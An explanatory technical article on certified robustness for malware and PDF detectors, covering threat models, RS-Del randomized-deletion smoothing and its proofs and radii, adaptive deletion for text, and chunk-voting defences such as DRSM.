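# Certified and verifiable robustness for malware and PDF detectors

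## What would it mean to prove that a malware detector cannot be evaded?

Malware is software built to harm the people whose computers run it, for instance by encrypting their disks for ransom or stealing their passwords. A malware detector labels a file malicious or benign. For decades detectors relied mainly on signatures, which are hand-written patterns that match known malicious files. A signature rarely catches a new program, even one that does the same thing as an old one. A machine learning model trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled files can pick up regularities that carry over to new files. But an attacker who can alter a malicious file without breaking it can often find an alteration that makes the model label it benign. Research on certified robustness tries to prove that no such alteration exists within limits stated beforehand.

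### What a static detector reads

Static detection judges a file without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) and records its behaviour. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) compare the two in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Malware that runs cannot easily hide what it does, but running it takes time and equipment, and some malware first checks whether it is inside a virtual machine. Static analysis is fast, needs few resources, and can stop a file before anything executes. But as Anderson and Roth (2018) note in *EMBER*, static detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. Proofs in this field therefore address the narrower question of whether the verdict on a file stays the same when somebody edits the file, not whether the detector is always right.

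Most of the work on programs concerns the Windows portable executable, or PE file, the format of ordinary Windows programs and their libraries. A PE file begins with headers, which record details such as the type of machine, the size of the code and the address where execution starts. A section table then gives the name, position and size of each section. The sections themselves follow, and contain the machine code, data, icons, menus and a list of the functions that the program uses from Windows. The important fact for the proofs is that an attacker can put these contents in almost any order without changing what the program does, by correcting the pointers in the headers that connect the parts, as Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*.

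A PDF consists of a header, a body, a cross-reference table and a trailer. The body holds numbered objects, the table lists where each one starts, and the trailer identifies the root object, where a reader program begins. Objects refer to other objects, and keeping only the shortest chain of references from the root to each object turns the document into a tree. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a small malicious example in which the root's /OpenAction entry leads to an object containing a JavaScript exploit, which runs when the victim opens the document. Every object has an address in the tree, such as /Root/Metadata/Length, and PDF detectors use these addresses.

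Many detectors first convert a file into a list of numbers, called its features. The standard public feature set for PE files is EMBER, which Anderson and Roth released with data on 1.1 million files. It has eight groups of features: general file information, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, section properties, a histogram of byte values, a histogram that combines byte values with local randomness, and statistics about readable strings. The current version, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including PDF, and converts each file into 2,568 numbers. The usual classifier for these features is a large collection of decision trees. Features for PDFs can be simpler. The detector Hidost marks each of 6,087 tree addresses as present (1) or absent (0).

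The other kind of detector reads the raw bytes. The best-known example is MalConv, a neural network by Raff and colleagues. It replaces each byte value with a short list of numbers learned in training, then slides 128 pattern-detecting filters along the file in windows of 500 bytes. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and its last layers turn these responses into a probability that the file is malicious. This design suits a file format whose parts can appear in different places. Later work, such as *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023), usually fixes the input at two megabytes, padding shorter files with zeros and cutting off the end of longer ones.

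### Edits that leave the attack working

An attacker who edits malware to evade a detector has to keep it working, but the file formats allow many edits that do not break it. Off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program, and the attacker can reorder functions in the code. In a PDF, they can insert pages from a harmless document or delete the field that gives the exploit's length, which many PDF readers do not need. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which lengthening a malicious PDF was enough to get it past Gmail's scanner.

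Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, and the first proofs of robustness were also for these classifiers. The attacker changes each pixel slightly, and the standard model of the attack is a ball containing every image x′ whose distance from the original x, ‖x′ − x‖ under some norm, is at most a small number ε. A small distance is a proxy for the picture looking the same to a person. Gimenez and colleagues point out that the target of a malware attack will not look at the file's binary content, so a modified program loses little of its usefulness to the attacker however large the modification. For example, a victim who only double-clicks an icon will not notice a megabyte of padding.

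The pixel ball also fails on files for more mechanical reasons. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) add a pixel-style perturbation of −0.09, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.1 to the four bytes 78, 74, 2D and 00 (in hexadecimal), and the result is not a sequence of bytes. Restricting the attacker to whole numbers would still not make the ball suitable for files, because closeness between byte values means nothing. In Intel machine code, for example, the byte 74 can stand for "jump if equal" and its neighbour 75 for "jump if not equal". A norm also compares two files position by position, so it needs files of the same length and misjudges even slight shifts. If an attacker inserts one byte at the front, every later byte moves along by one, and nearly the whole file counts as changed.

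Edit distance deals with the last two problems. It is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another, so the inserted byte counts as one edit. It is less clear whether edit distance measures anything an attacker cares about. Huang and colleagues defend it as a rough measure of an attacker's effort, since many attacks work by repeated small edits and the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, but they concede that some attacks make millions of edits.

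### The certificate

Write f for the detector, x for a file and N(x) for the set of files into which the attacker may turn x. A certificate for x is a proof that

f(x) = f(x′) for all x′ in N(x).

What a proof guarantees depends on N(x), which comes from the threat model, the statement of which edits the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues define N(x) as every file within edit distance r of x, and the largest r for which the proof succeeds is that file's certified radius. Saha and colleagues let the attacker change or add bytes in one contiguous stretch. Chen and colleagues allow insertions or deletions in a limited number of branches directly under a PDF's root. Once a certificate exists, the attacker's knowledge matters little, because the condition covers every member of N(x) and so holds even against someone who knows all the detector's internals and has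 unlimited computing power. Defences without proofs have a poor record by comparison. Huang and colleagues recall that researchers had defeated six of nine defences in papers accepted for the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR, months before it took place.

N(x) normally contains many files that no attacker would want, since overwriting 128 arbitrary bytes of a program will probably make it crash. Including these files does no harm to the proof, because a guarantee over the larger set also covers the working variants. They are also hard to exclude exactly. Whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, so nobody can simply list the working variants. The drawback is that a detector that catches every working variant may still fail to be certified because of a broken file in N(x). Leaving out edits that attackers do make is the serious mistake, because the proof is then correct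 but doesn't cover those attacks.

Testing every file in N(x) is impractical. With a radius of 128 bytes, substitutions at 128 fixed positions alone give 255¹²⁸ files, or more than 10³⁰⁸, because each byte can take 255 other values. At a billion queries a second, testing them would take over 10²⁹¹ years. Huang and colleagues put the count for a 10-kilobyte file above 10⁶⁰⁶ when insertions, deletions and the choice of positions are included. Even substitutions at four known positions would require about 4.2 billion queries. A usable proof therefore has to cover all the files in N(x) together, without testing each one. The method in *RS-Del* needs only a few thousand queries.

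Reasoning about everything in N(x) together usually means computing a bound. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness for neural networks, describe the problem as minimising the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the score for the other class. If the smallest margin in N(x) is above zero, the verdict cannot change. Finding that minimum exactly is NP-complete for neural networks, so exact methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size, and most verifiers instead compute a number guaranteed to be at or below the minimum. If the true minimum is 0.3 and the verifier computes −0.1, it has to answer "not verified" even though the file is robust. A more precise verifier might compute 0.2 and certify the file. Neither verifier can certify a fragile file, because its true minimum is zero or less, and so is any number below it. A failed verification is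 only weak evidence of fragility, since the bound may be too loose.

Certificates that depend on sampling give a slightly weaker guarantee. A deterministic certificate involves no chance; Saha and colleagues get theirs by counting votes over fixed pieces of the file. A probabilistic certificate comes from running the detector on randomly altered copies of the file and estimating how often it gives each answer. An unlucky sample can make the file look more robust than it is, so the verifier sets the risk in advance. At the 0.05 level that Huang and colleagues use, the procedure has at most a 5 percent chance of issuing a false certificate for a given file. This is the chance of a sampling error, not the share of attacks that succeed, and a larger sample can reduce it.

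### One file or every file, bytes or features

The definition above concerns a single file. Researchers compute certificates for the files in a test set and report how many succeeded, and for malware that somebody writes next month that share is only a forecast. A global guarantee covers all inputs at once. Gimenez and colleagues give a clean example. Let M be a set of transformations, φ the function that turns a program into features, f the classifier's score and τ the threshold at or above which the verdict is malicious. The detector is robust if, for every program P and every program P′ that transformations in M can make out of P,

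f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

The condition is not tied to particular test files and does not limit the number of transformations. It allows edits to make a benign program look suspicious, which is acceptable because attackers have little reason to want that. One way to meet the condition is to use a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature value rises.

Some certificates cover edits to the file, while others cover changes to the features that φ computes from it, and a radius in one does not convert into a radius in the other. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why for software in general. The feature function usually has no inverse, so a changed list of features may match no file at all. For example, a list can combine a file size of ten bytes with forty sections. A single edit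 to the file also changes many features at once. Adding a section raises the section count and the file size, and shifts the histogram of byte values.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026), for example, certifies a Windows malware detector within a radius of feature changes. Such a result shows which file edits are safe only when combined with a second argument that bounds how far each edit can move the features. Sometimes no such argument exists. The PDF detector PDFrate counts pages, keywords and pixels, and Chen and colleagues observe that inserting pages can raise the page count to the largest integer the program can store. They therefore chose Hidost's present-or-absent features. In their data, whatever an attacker inserts under /Pages can switch at most 1,195 features from 0 to 1, which is a large set of changes but bounded enough for a verifier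 to work with.

### Counting what a detector gets right

Papers in this field report three figures above all, and an invented test set of ten files shows how they differ.

| File | Truth | Verdict | Certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | malicious | malicious | 200 |
| B | malicious | malicious | 150 |
| C | malicious | malicious | 90 |
| D | malicious | malicious | 0 |
| E | malicious | benign | 180 |
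| F | benign | benign | 300 |
| G | benign | benign | 100 |
| H | benign | benign | 60 |
| I | benign | benign | 10 |
| J | benign | malicious | 130 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked files that the detector classifies correctly. The detector gets E and J wrong, so its clean accuracy is 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags as malicious, here one in five, or 20 percent. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of all files that the detector classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. At 50 bytes, six files qualify (A, B, C, F, G and H), so certified accuracy is 60 percent. At 128 bytes, only A, B and F qualify, so it is 30 percent. File E has a radius of 180 bytes but does not count, because its certificate only proves that the detector will keep misclassifying it.

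Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of files that are both correctly classified and robust. Files C, D, G, H and I might withstand every edit of up to 128 bytes without the verifier being able to prove it. Attacks give an upper bound. If someone finds edits within 128 bytes that flip D and I, the true share lies between 30 and 60 percent. The denominator also varies between papers. Huang and colleagues count benign and malicious files together, whereas Chen and colleagues compute their version, verified robust accuracy, on 3,416 malicious PDFs only. On malicious files alone, the invented detector scores two out of five at 128 bytes, or 40 percent.

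These figures mean little without the false positive rate. A detector that labels every file malicious gives a verdict no edit can change. Its certified accuracy on the ten files would be 50 percent at any radius, well above the 30 percent in the example, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore tend to fix the false positive rate before comparing detectors. Joyce and colleagues report that their baseline model catches 94.48 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and add that many detection tasks require a rate below 0.1 percent. Huang and colleagues tune their models to 0.5 percent, which would still mean about 500 false alarms on a computer with 100,000 harmless files.

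## How can deleting random bytes guarantee robustness to byte edits?

Changing a few bytes may change the verdict of a model that reads raw bytes. Randomized smoothing makes such a model (the base classifier) steadier by having it label many randomly damaged copies of the input and returning the majority label. A small edit to the input barely changes which damaged copies are likely to appear, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority. For images, the damage is usually Gaussian noise, a small random amount added to each pixel. Such noise does not suit bytes, so RS-Del (Huang et al., NeurIPS 2023) deletes random bytes instead.

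The proof depends only on the base classifier's votes, so the classifier can be any model that accepts a partial file, even one that the defender can only query over the internet. Huang and colleagues use MalConv. A detector that runs the program cannot be used, because a program with most of its bytes missing does not run.

### From deleted bytes to a radius

For a given file, the procedure has five steps.

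1. Copy the file, deleting each byte independently with probability p. The surviving bytes close up, so the copy is a shorter file. At p = 0.995 a one-megabyte program shrinks to about 5,000 bytes.
2. Have the base classifier label the copy. Do this for 1,000 copies and take the majority label as the verdict.
3. Make 4,000 fresh copies and count how many of them get the winning label.
4. From that count, compute a number μ that lies at or below the true winning share with 95 percent confidence.
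5. If μ is below one half, abstain. Otherwise convert μ and p into a certified radius.

The true share is the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a random copy. Computing it exactly would mean trying all 2ⁿ ways of deleting bytes from a file of n bytes, so the procedure samples. Step 3 needs fresh copies because reusing the vote that picked the winning label would slightly overestimate that label's share.

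A model trained on whole files does badly on fragments, so Huang and colleagues train MalConv on files with bytes randomly deleted. During training, they keep at least 500 bytes of each file, which is the width of MalConv's window.

### What each kind of edit can do to the vote

A file's score is the probability that a random copy of it is labeled "malicious". Suppose the smoothed detector classifies a file as malicious, and the file's score is at least μ. If an attacker edits r bytes, the proof must bound how far the score can fall.

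Take overwriting first. Imagine deleting the same positions from the original and from the edited file. With probability pʳ the deletions remove all r of the altered positions. The two copies are then identical and get the same label. In all other cases, which have a total probability of 1 − pʳ, the copies may differ, and the proof assumes the worst, namely that each such copy was malicious before the edit and is benign after it. So the edited file's score is at least

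μ − (1 − pʳ) = μ − 1 + pʳ.

At p = 0.995, ten overwritten bytes can lower the score by at most 4.9 percentage points.

An attacker who only inserts bytes does less damage, because all the original content remains. Random deletion removes all r inserted bytes with probability pʳ. This leaves a copy of the original with some bytes randomly deleted, which the base classifier labels malicious with probability at least μ. The score is therefore at least μpʳ.

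For an attacker who only deletes, the argument runs backwards. The original is now the edited file plus r extra bytes. A random copy of the original loses all the extra bytes with probability pʳ, and is then a random copy of the edited file. Write s for the edited file's score. The remaining copies can contribute at most 1 − pʳ to the original's score, so μ ≤ pʳs + 1 − pʳ, and rearranging gives

s ≥ 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ.

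The verdict is safe as long as the bound stays at or above one half. Solving for r and rounding down gives the radius for each attacker:

- overwriting: log(3/2 − μ) / log p
- inserting only: log(1/(2μ)) / log p
- deleting only: log(2(1 − μ)) / log p

The insertion and deletion radii here are swapped relative to the table in *RS-Del*, which counts edits from the attacked file back to the original. Its insertion row therefore applies to an attacker who deletes bytes, and its deletion row applies to one who inserts them. The radii here count the attacker's edits to the original file. At p = 0.995, they are as follows.

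| Lower bound μ on the winning share | Overwriting (bytes) | Inserting only | Deleting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99925 | 137 | 138 | 1,297 |
| 0.90 | 101 | 117 | 321 |
| 0.75 | 57 | 80 | 138 |
| 0.60 | 21 | 36 | 44 |

The large radii for deletion make sense because the copies were already missing nearly all their bytes. If almost every fragment of a program looks malicious, removing part of the program does not help the attacker much.

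### Attacks that mix edits

Real attacks combine all three operations, and they can be handled by looking at the bytes that the edits leave unchanged. Suppose an attacker turns the file ABCDE into AXCE by overwriting B with X and deleting D. The bytes A, C and E appear in both files in the same order, so ACE is a common subsequence of the two. Deleting B and D from the original gives ACE, and inserting X then gives the edited file. The bounds for deletion and insertion therefore apply one after the other.

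Say the attacker makes s substitutions, a insertions and d deletions. The original has s + d bytes outside the core, so the core's score is at least 1 − (1 − μ)/pˢ⁺ᵈ. The edited file has s + a bytes outside the core, so its score is at least pˢ⁺ᵃ times that:

pˢ⁺ᵃ − (1 − μ)pᵃ⁻ᵈ.

Huang and colleagues derive the same expression slightly differently. They pair up deletion patterns using the longest common subsequence of the two files, which gives the best bound. Each pattern that reduces the original file to some part of this subsequence is paired with one that reduces the edited file to the same remainder. The base classifier therefore gives the same label in both cases, and the probabilities of the two patterns differ only by a constant factor, p raised to the difference in length between the files. The votes on paired patterns carry over from one file to the other, and the proof assumes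 the worst case for all other patterns.

Among all mixtures of r edits, r substitutions lower the bound most, because each one both removes an original byte and adds a foreign one. The overwriting bound μ − 1 + pʳ therefore holds for every mixture of up to r edits, and its radius is the certified radius for edit distance. If the attacker can insert and delete bytes but not substitute them, the worst case is r insertions.

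A detector that only deletes bytes can withstand an attacker who adds them. Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the noise has to resemble the attack. Two nearby files only need to produce similar random copies, and deletion achieves this even for files of different lengths because it can reduce both to the same remainder. It also shortens the copies, so classifying them takes less compute.

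Huang and colleagues use a looser bound than the best possible one, which can reduce the certified radius. Proofs for smoothed classifiers usually rely on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics that identifies the worst possible base classifier exactly. Applying it requires ranking all possible copies by how much likelier they are under one input than under the other. With deletion, these likelihoods are hard to compute because the same copy can arise in many ways. For example, removing either A from AAB leaves AB.

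### Why the radius has a ceiling

Suppose p is 0.995 and all 4,000 copies are classified as malicious. The true share might still be slightly below 100 percent, since a share of 99.99 percent would often give the same result. The lowest share with at least a 5 percent chance of giving this result is 0.05 raised to the power 1/4000, or 0.99925, and this is μ. Then 3/2 − μ is 0.50075, and dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of 0.995 gives 137.98, which rounds down to a certified radius of 137 bytes.

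If μ were exactly 1, the same calculation would give 138.28, and so a radius of 138. About 230 more unanimous votes would be enough to reach that radius. Adding still more votes could not raise it to 139, because the upper limit, log(1/2)/log p, depends only on p.

A better proof using the same information could not raise the limit either. Consider a base classifier that answers "benign" whenever a copy contains the byte FF, and a malicious program without any such byte. The classifier labels every copy of the program malicious, so μ is 1. Now the attacker inserts 139 FF bytes. A copy is still labeled malicious only if all 139 are deleted, which happens 49.8 percent of the time, so the verdict flips to benign. MalConv presumably doesn't behave like this, but a certificate based only on vote counts cannot rule it out. Certifying a larger radius requires a larger p or some knowledge of how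 the base classifier works.

Raising p raises the ceiling on the edits that can be certified, but it leaves the detector fewer bytes to work from. The ceiling is close to 0.69/(1 − p) bytes, and a copy of an n-byte file keeps (1 − p)n bytes on average, so the two multiply to about 0.69n. To certify edits amounting to 1 percent of a file's length, the detector has to work from copies of about 69 bytes, regardless of the file's size. For 10 percent, it has about seven bytes. This is why *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes RS-Del's certificates as meaningful only against small edits.

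### Radii on real programs

Huang and colleagues measured radii mainly on the Sleipnir2 dataset, whose test portion has 6,905 malicious and 6,999 benign Windows programs. The malware comes from the public repository VirusShare. The benign files come from a Windows 7 virtual machine on which the researchers had installed more than 300 software packages.

| Deletion probability p | Ceiling (bytes) | Median certified radius (bytes) |
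|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 |

The median radius is at or just below the maximum in every row, so for at least half of the files the vote is close to unanimous and p limits the radius. At p = 99.5 percent, a file keeps a radius of 137 with up to six dissenting votes in 4,000.

The main result, a certified accuracy of 91 percent at a radius of 128 bytes, also comes from the 99.5 percent deletion rate. A file counts towards that accuracy only if the lower bound on its winning share is at least about 97.4 percent. Huang and colleagues regard a deletion rate of 99.5 percent as the best compromise, because clean accuracy drops sharply at 99.9 percent.

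The median radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06 percent of the length of the file, but hand-written signatures often depend on fewer bytes. Huang and colleagues ran a set of rules for YARA, a signature tool common in industry, on a sample of programs, and 83 percent of the matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes each. An attacker could defeat most of those rules with edits of a size that the smoothed detector provably withstands on most of the Sleipnir2 files.

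Huang and colleagues provide less evidence from a second dataset, VTFeed, which consists of programs that passed through the scanning service VirusTotal during two weeks of 2020. They could not load it onto their computing cluster under its terms of use, and they tested only p = 97 percent and 99 percent. The median radii were 22 and 68 bytes, again equal to the ceilings. Clean accuracy was clearly lower than on Sleipnir2, so the 91 percent figure is not a reliable forecast for files in general.

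Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can classify a program from one byte in 200 because some clues, such as file size and the frequencies of byte values, survive deletion, and others recur throughout the file, so that losing one occurrence leaves the rest. The 1,000 copies behind a verdict together contain over 99 percent of the file's bytes at p = 99.5 percent, but only about 63 percent at 99.9 percent, where Huang and colleagues say they cover almost the whole file. I doubt that coverage matters much, since each vote is based on a single copy. For the smallest files in the test set, which have about 1,500 bytes, the radius at 99.5 percent reaches 9 percent of the length, and a typical copy keeps seven or eight bytes. The base classifier can learn little from such a copy except the length and a few byte values, which suggests that Sleipnir2 may be an easy dataset, a possibility Huang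 and colleagues also raise.

### Giving malicious files a larger radius

The calculations so far treat both verdicts alike, but attackers mostly want malware to look benign. RS-Del can certify a larger radius for malicious files in exchange for a smaller one for benign files. It does this by lowering the share of malicious votes needed to call a file malicious from one half to a threshold η, which may be as low as 1 percent. An attacker then has to push the malicious share below η, which takes more edits. Replacing one half with η in the formulas gives a malicious file a radius of log(1 + η − μ)/log p, which is at most log η/log p. For a benign file the maximum is log(1 − η)/log p, which approaches zero as η falls.

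Huang and colleagues measured the effect on Sleipnir2 at p = 99.5 percent. Ceilings are in brackets.

| Threshold η | Median radius, malicious files (bytes) | Median radius, benign files (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 (138) | 137 (138) |
| 10% | 455 (459) | 20 (21) |
| 5% | 578 (597) | 10 (10) |
| 1% | 582 (918) | 1 (2) |
| 0.5% | 506 (1,057) | 0 (0) |

Lowering the threshold η from 50 to 5 percent roughly quadruples the radius for malware. Below 5 percent the ceiling keeps rising, but the actual radius stalls and then falls. This is likely because Huang and colleagues made the base classifier stricter at each step to hold the false positive rate at 0.5 percent, since a low threshold would otherwise flag many more benign files. A stricter base classifier also casts fewer malicious votes on malware, so the votes are no longer unanimous and the radius falls short of the higher ceiling.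 The medians imply that the lower bound on the malicious share of votes for a typical malicious file is 99.5 percent at η = 5 percent, about 96 percent at 1 percent and about 93 percent at 0.5 percent.

For a defender who cares only about evasion, 5 percent looks better than 1 percent. The radius is four bytes smaller on malware, but it is 10 instead of 1 on benign files.

### Deleting whole instructions

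An attacker who modifies code usually works with whole instructions, which vary in length in Intel machine code. For example, the byte 55 is the instruction "push ebp", and the three bytes 83 EC 5C are "sub esp, 5Ch". Deleting individual bytes splits multi-byte instructions. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that first runs the file through Ghidra, a disassembler, to mark where each instruction begins and ends. The mechanism then keeps or deletes each instruction as a whole. It still keeps or deletes bytes outside instructions, such as those in the headers, one at a time.

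The proof works for a sequence of any items, so the ceilings are the same numbers, counted in items instead of bytes. At p = 99.5 percent, the median radius is 137 items. Replacing a six-byte instruction with another one counts as one edit instead of up to six, so this is a stronger guarantee against attacks on code than 137 bytes. Clean accuracy hardly differs.

The radius counts edits to the instructions that the disassembler finds in the edited file. Changing one byte in the middle of an instruction can alter its length, and the disassembler may then split the following bytes differently. One changed byte can therefore count as several instruction edits, so a radius of 137 instructions does not necessarily cover every change of up to 137 bytes.

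### Masking instead of deleting

RS-Del closely resembles a method developed for images. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep a small random set of pixels and mask the rest with a special "no value" marker. Like RS-Del, their method takes a vote over many such copies. Its median certificate covers changes to 8 pixels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 16 pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

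Huang and colleagues adapted the method to files as a point of comparison. If a copy keeps k of n bytes and the attacker overwrites r, the score of the edited file is at least

μ − 1 + C(n − r, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bytes out of n. The fraction is the chance that none of the altered bytes is among those kept, so it plays the part that pʳ plays in RS-Del. The difference is that a masked copy preserves the position of every byte. An inserted byte shifts all the later ones, so copies of the two files no longer match, and randomized ablation certifies substitutions only.

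Even for substitutions alone, Huang and colleagues prove that RS-Del's bound is never lower than masking's, given the same vote share and the same proportion of bytes deleted or masked. The difference is tiny for real files. It is about 0.00002 for a one-megabyte program with 128 overwritten bytes and copies that keep 5,000 bytes. RS-Del has higher certified accuracy at every radius in the experiments, but with bounds this close, that advantage must come mostly from the base classifier. MalConv learned more slowly from heavily masked files and ended with a higher training error, even after Huang and colleagues adjusted the training to help it.

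RS-Del's proof avoids the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which may make its bound looser than necessary. For substitutions, the bound is probably close to the best possible, because it matches the certificate for randomized ablation, which is known to be the best possible for its own mechanism given only the vote share. There is no similar benchmark for insertions and deletions.

### Letting the deletion rate follow the length

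The same research group has since extended the method to text. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes words instead of bytes and allows more than two classes. With several classes, the radius also depends on how close the runner-up is, so the verifier computes an upper bound μ₂ on the runner-up's share, and the radius becomes log((2 + μ₂ − μ)/2)/log p. With two classes, μ₂ is 1 − μ, and the formula reduces to the one for bytes. The median radii are 2 words for news topics and film reviews and between 6 and 8 words for spam and unreliable news. On the spam data p was 90 percent, which limits the radius to 6 words. The typical email reaches that limit, as the typical program does with byte deletion.

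A fixed p suits neither short inputs nor long ones. Deleting 90 percent of a ten-word headline leaves a single word, while a long article could lose far more than 90 percent and remain recognisable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the deletion rate depend on the number of words n:

rate = max(p₀, 1 − k/n).

Here p₀ is a minimum rate and k is roughly the number of words that survive in a long text. For the spam data, p₀ was 90 percent and k was 23, so a 1,000-word email loses 97.7 percent of its words and keeps 23. At a constant rate of 97.7 percent, the ceiling would be 29 words instead of 6.

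An attacker who changes the length of a text now also changes its deletion rate, which complicates the proof. Under a fixed rate, the probabilities of two paired deletion patterns differ by a constant factor. When the rates differ, the factor depends on how many words survive. If the edited text is shorter than the original, its deletion rate is lower and very short copies become rarer. The worst case for the defender is that the votes for the correct label came mainly from those copies, so the proof assumes they did. It assigns the votes first to the copies that lose the most probability, then to the next worst, until it has accounted for the known share. This is a knapsack problem, which here means filling a quota of weight with the items that have the lowest value per unit of weight.

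The resulting bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and the number of edits of each kind between them. To certify a radius, the verifier checks every way of dividing that many edits into insertions, deletions and substitutions, and it stops at the first radius where one of them fails. When the deletion rate is constant, the bound matches the RS-Del bound, apart from a term typically smaller than 10⁻⁷. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups the training texts by length and searches for the number of surviving words that yields the largest radius in each group.

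The gains vary by dataset. On spam emails, the mean certified radius is 5.0 words with a fixed deletion rate of 90 percent, 6.3 with AdaptDel and 12.4 with AdaptDel+. On unreliable news articles, it is 4.9, 5.7 and 10.7. On film reviews, neither version adds more than about half a word to a radius of 2.4, and on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the mean stays below one word with all three methods. *AdaptDel* also reports that the number of texts inside the certified region grows by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional word of radius multiplies that number by about a million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to roughly five words.

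All four datasets are text, with average lengths between 134 and 270 words, and the base classifier is the language model RoBERTa. Huang and colleagues did not test AdaptDel on executables. Programs seem a natural use for it, since they range from a few kilobytes to many megabytes. If every copy kept about 5,000 bytes, the ceiling would be around 140 bytes for a one-megabyte program and around 1,400 for a ten-megabyte one. For the larger program, the base classifier would have to recognise malware with 99.95 percent of the bytes deleted. On Sleipnir2, MalConv was already struggling at 99.9 percent, although the files there were mostly much smaller, so it had far fewer bytes to read.

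## How does voting over chunks of a file limit what one block of bytes can do?

Random deletion certifies a few hundred bytes at most, partly because its proof covers edits anywhere in the file. Many attacks make all their edits in one place, for instance by appending a long stretch of a harmless program to a malicious one. Chunk voting takes advantage of this by cutting the file into blocks, labeling each block separately with a base classifier, and returning the majority label. An attacker who writes into one stretch of the file can't change the votes of the blocks outside it.

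Levine and Feizi devised the method in 2020 for image classifiers, to defend against attackers who cover one patch of a picture. They called it de-randomized smoothing because it replaces the random copies with a fixed list of pieces. Two groups then adapted it to Windows programs. Saha and colleagues built DRSM (De-Randomized Smoothed MalConv), and Daniel Gibert's group built the system described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*.

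### Training on pieces

In the Gibert group's system, each training example is a chunk of z bytes cut from a random position in a file. The researchers tried values of z from 512 to 4,096. The chunk takes the label of its file, and the base classifier receives no other part of the file as input. To judge a new file, the detector cuts it into consecutive, non-overlapping chunks, starting at the first byte, and the base classifier labels each one. If the vote is tied, the detector labels the file malicious.

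Many chunks get a misleading label in training. An icon or a standard library routine inside malware is labeled malicious, even though it looks the same in a harmless program. The base classifier is therefore less accurate on single chunks than the detector is on whole files, where the majority vote corrects many of the errors. The votes also show an analyst which parts of a file look malicious.

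DRSM uses far fewer and larger pieces. It divides its two-megabyte input into 4 to 24 windows, and a number after the name gives the count, so DRSM-8 has eight windows of 256 kilobytes. Saha and colleagues also train a separate copy of MalConv for each window position, so one copy always processes the start of the file, where the headers are, and another always processes the end.

A file has few enough chunks or windows that the detector can classify all of them, whereas random deletion has to rely on sampling. The certificate is therefore deterministic, and it can be proved using only the classifications that produced the verdict.

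### How many votes a block can change

Suppose an attacker overwrites one block of p bytes. If the block starts at a chunk boundary, it touches p/z chunks, rounded up. If it starts anywhere else, it may spill into one more. The number of chunks it touches is therefore at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 512-byte chunks, a block of 1,000 bytes touches at most three.

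The proof assumes that every chunk the block touches voted malicious before and votes benign afterwards. Each of these chunks takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the malicious lead shrinks by two. If n_m chunks vote malicious and n_b vote benign, the malicious verdict is safe when

n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.

A benign verdict needs one more vote, because ties go the other way.

Inserted bytes do less damage. They form new chunks, which can vote benign, but the original chunks are still there and still vote malicious. Each new chunk reduces the lead by one instead of two, and Gibert and colleagues give the condition as

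n_m ≥ n_b + Δ.

For example, a file of 512,000 bytes has 1,000 chunks of 512 bytes. If 900 chunks vote malicious and 100 vote benign, the lead is 800. For overwriting, Δ can be as large as 400, so the certificate covers an overwritten block of up to 399 × 512 = 204,288 bytes, about 40 percent of the file. The worst result is a tie at 500 votes each, which still counts as malicious. For an insertion, Δ can be as large as 800, so the certificate covers up to 799 × 512 = 409,088 inserted bytes.

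The insertion condition requires a lead that is one vote too small if the new bytes first fill up a partly empty chunk. Suppose a file has three chunks that all vote malicious, and the last chunk has one free byte. For an insertion of 1,024 bytes, Δ is 3, so the condition certifies the file. But the first inserted byte goes into the last chunk, and the other 1,023 bytes make two new chunks. If the last chunk's vote flips and both new chunks vote benign, benign wins by three votes to two. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 covers this case. In the larger example, the certificate for 409,088 bytes still holds if the attacker adds them at the end, because that file consists of full chunks and the new bytes start another one.

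### Where a majority must fail

A large enough block can overturn even a unanimous vote. If all N votes are malicious and the attacker overwrites half the file, starting in the middle of a chunk, the block touches N/2 + 1 chunks, a majority. If the attacker instead inserts a block as long as the file, its N new votes can tie the N original ones. Flipping one of the original votes then makes the verdict benign, and the attacker can usually do this by filling a partly empty chunk or editing the headers.

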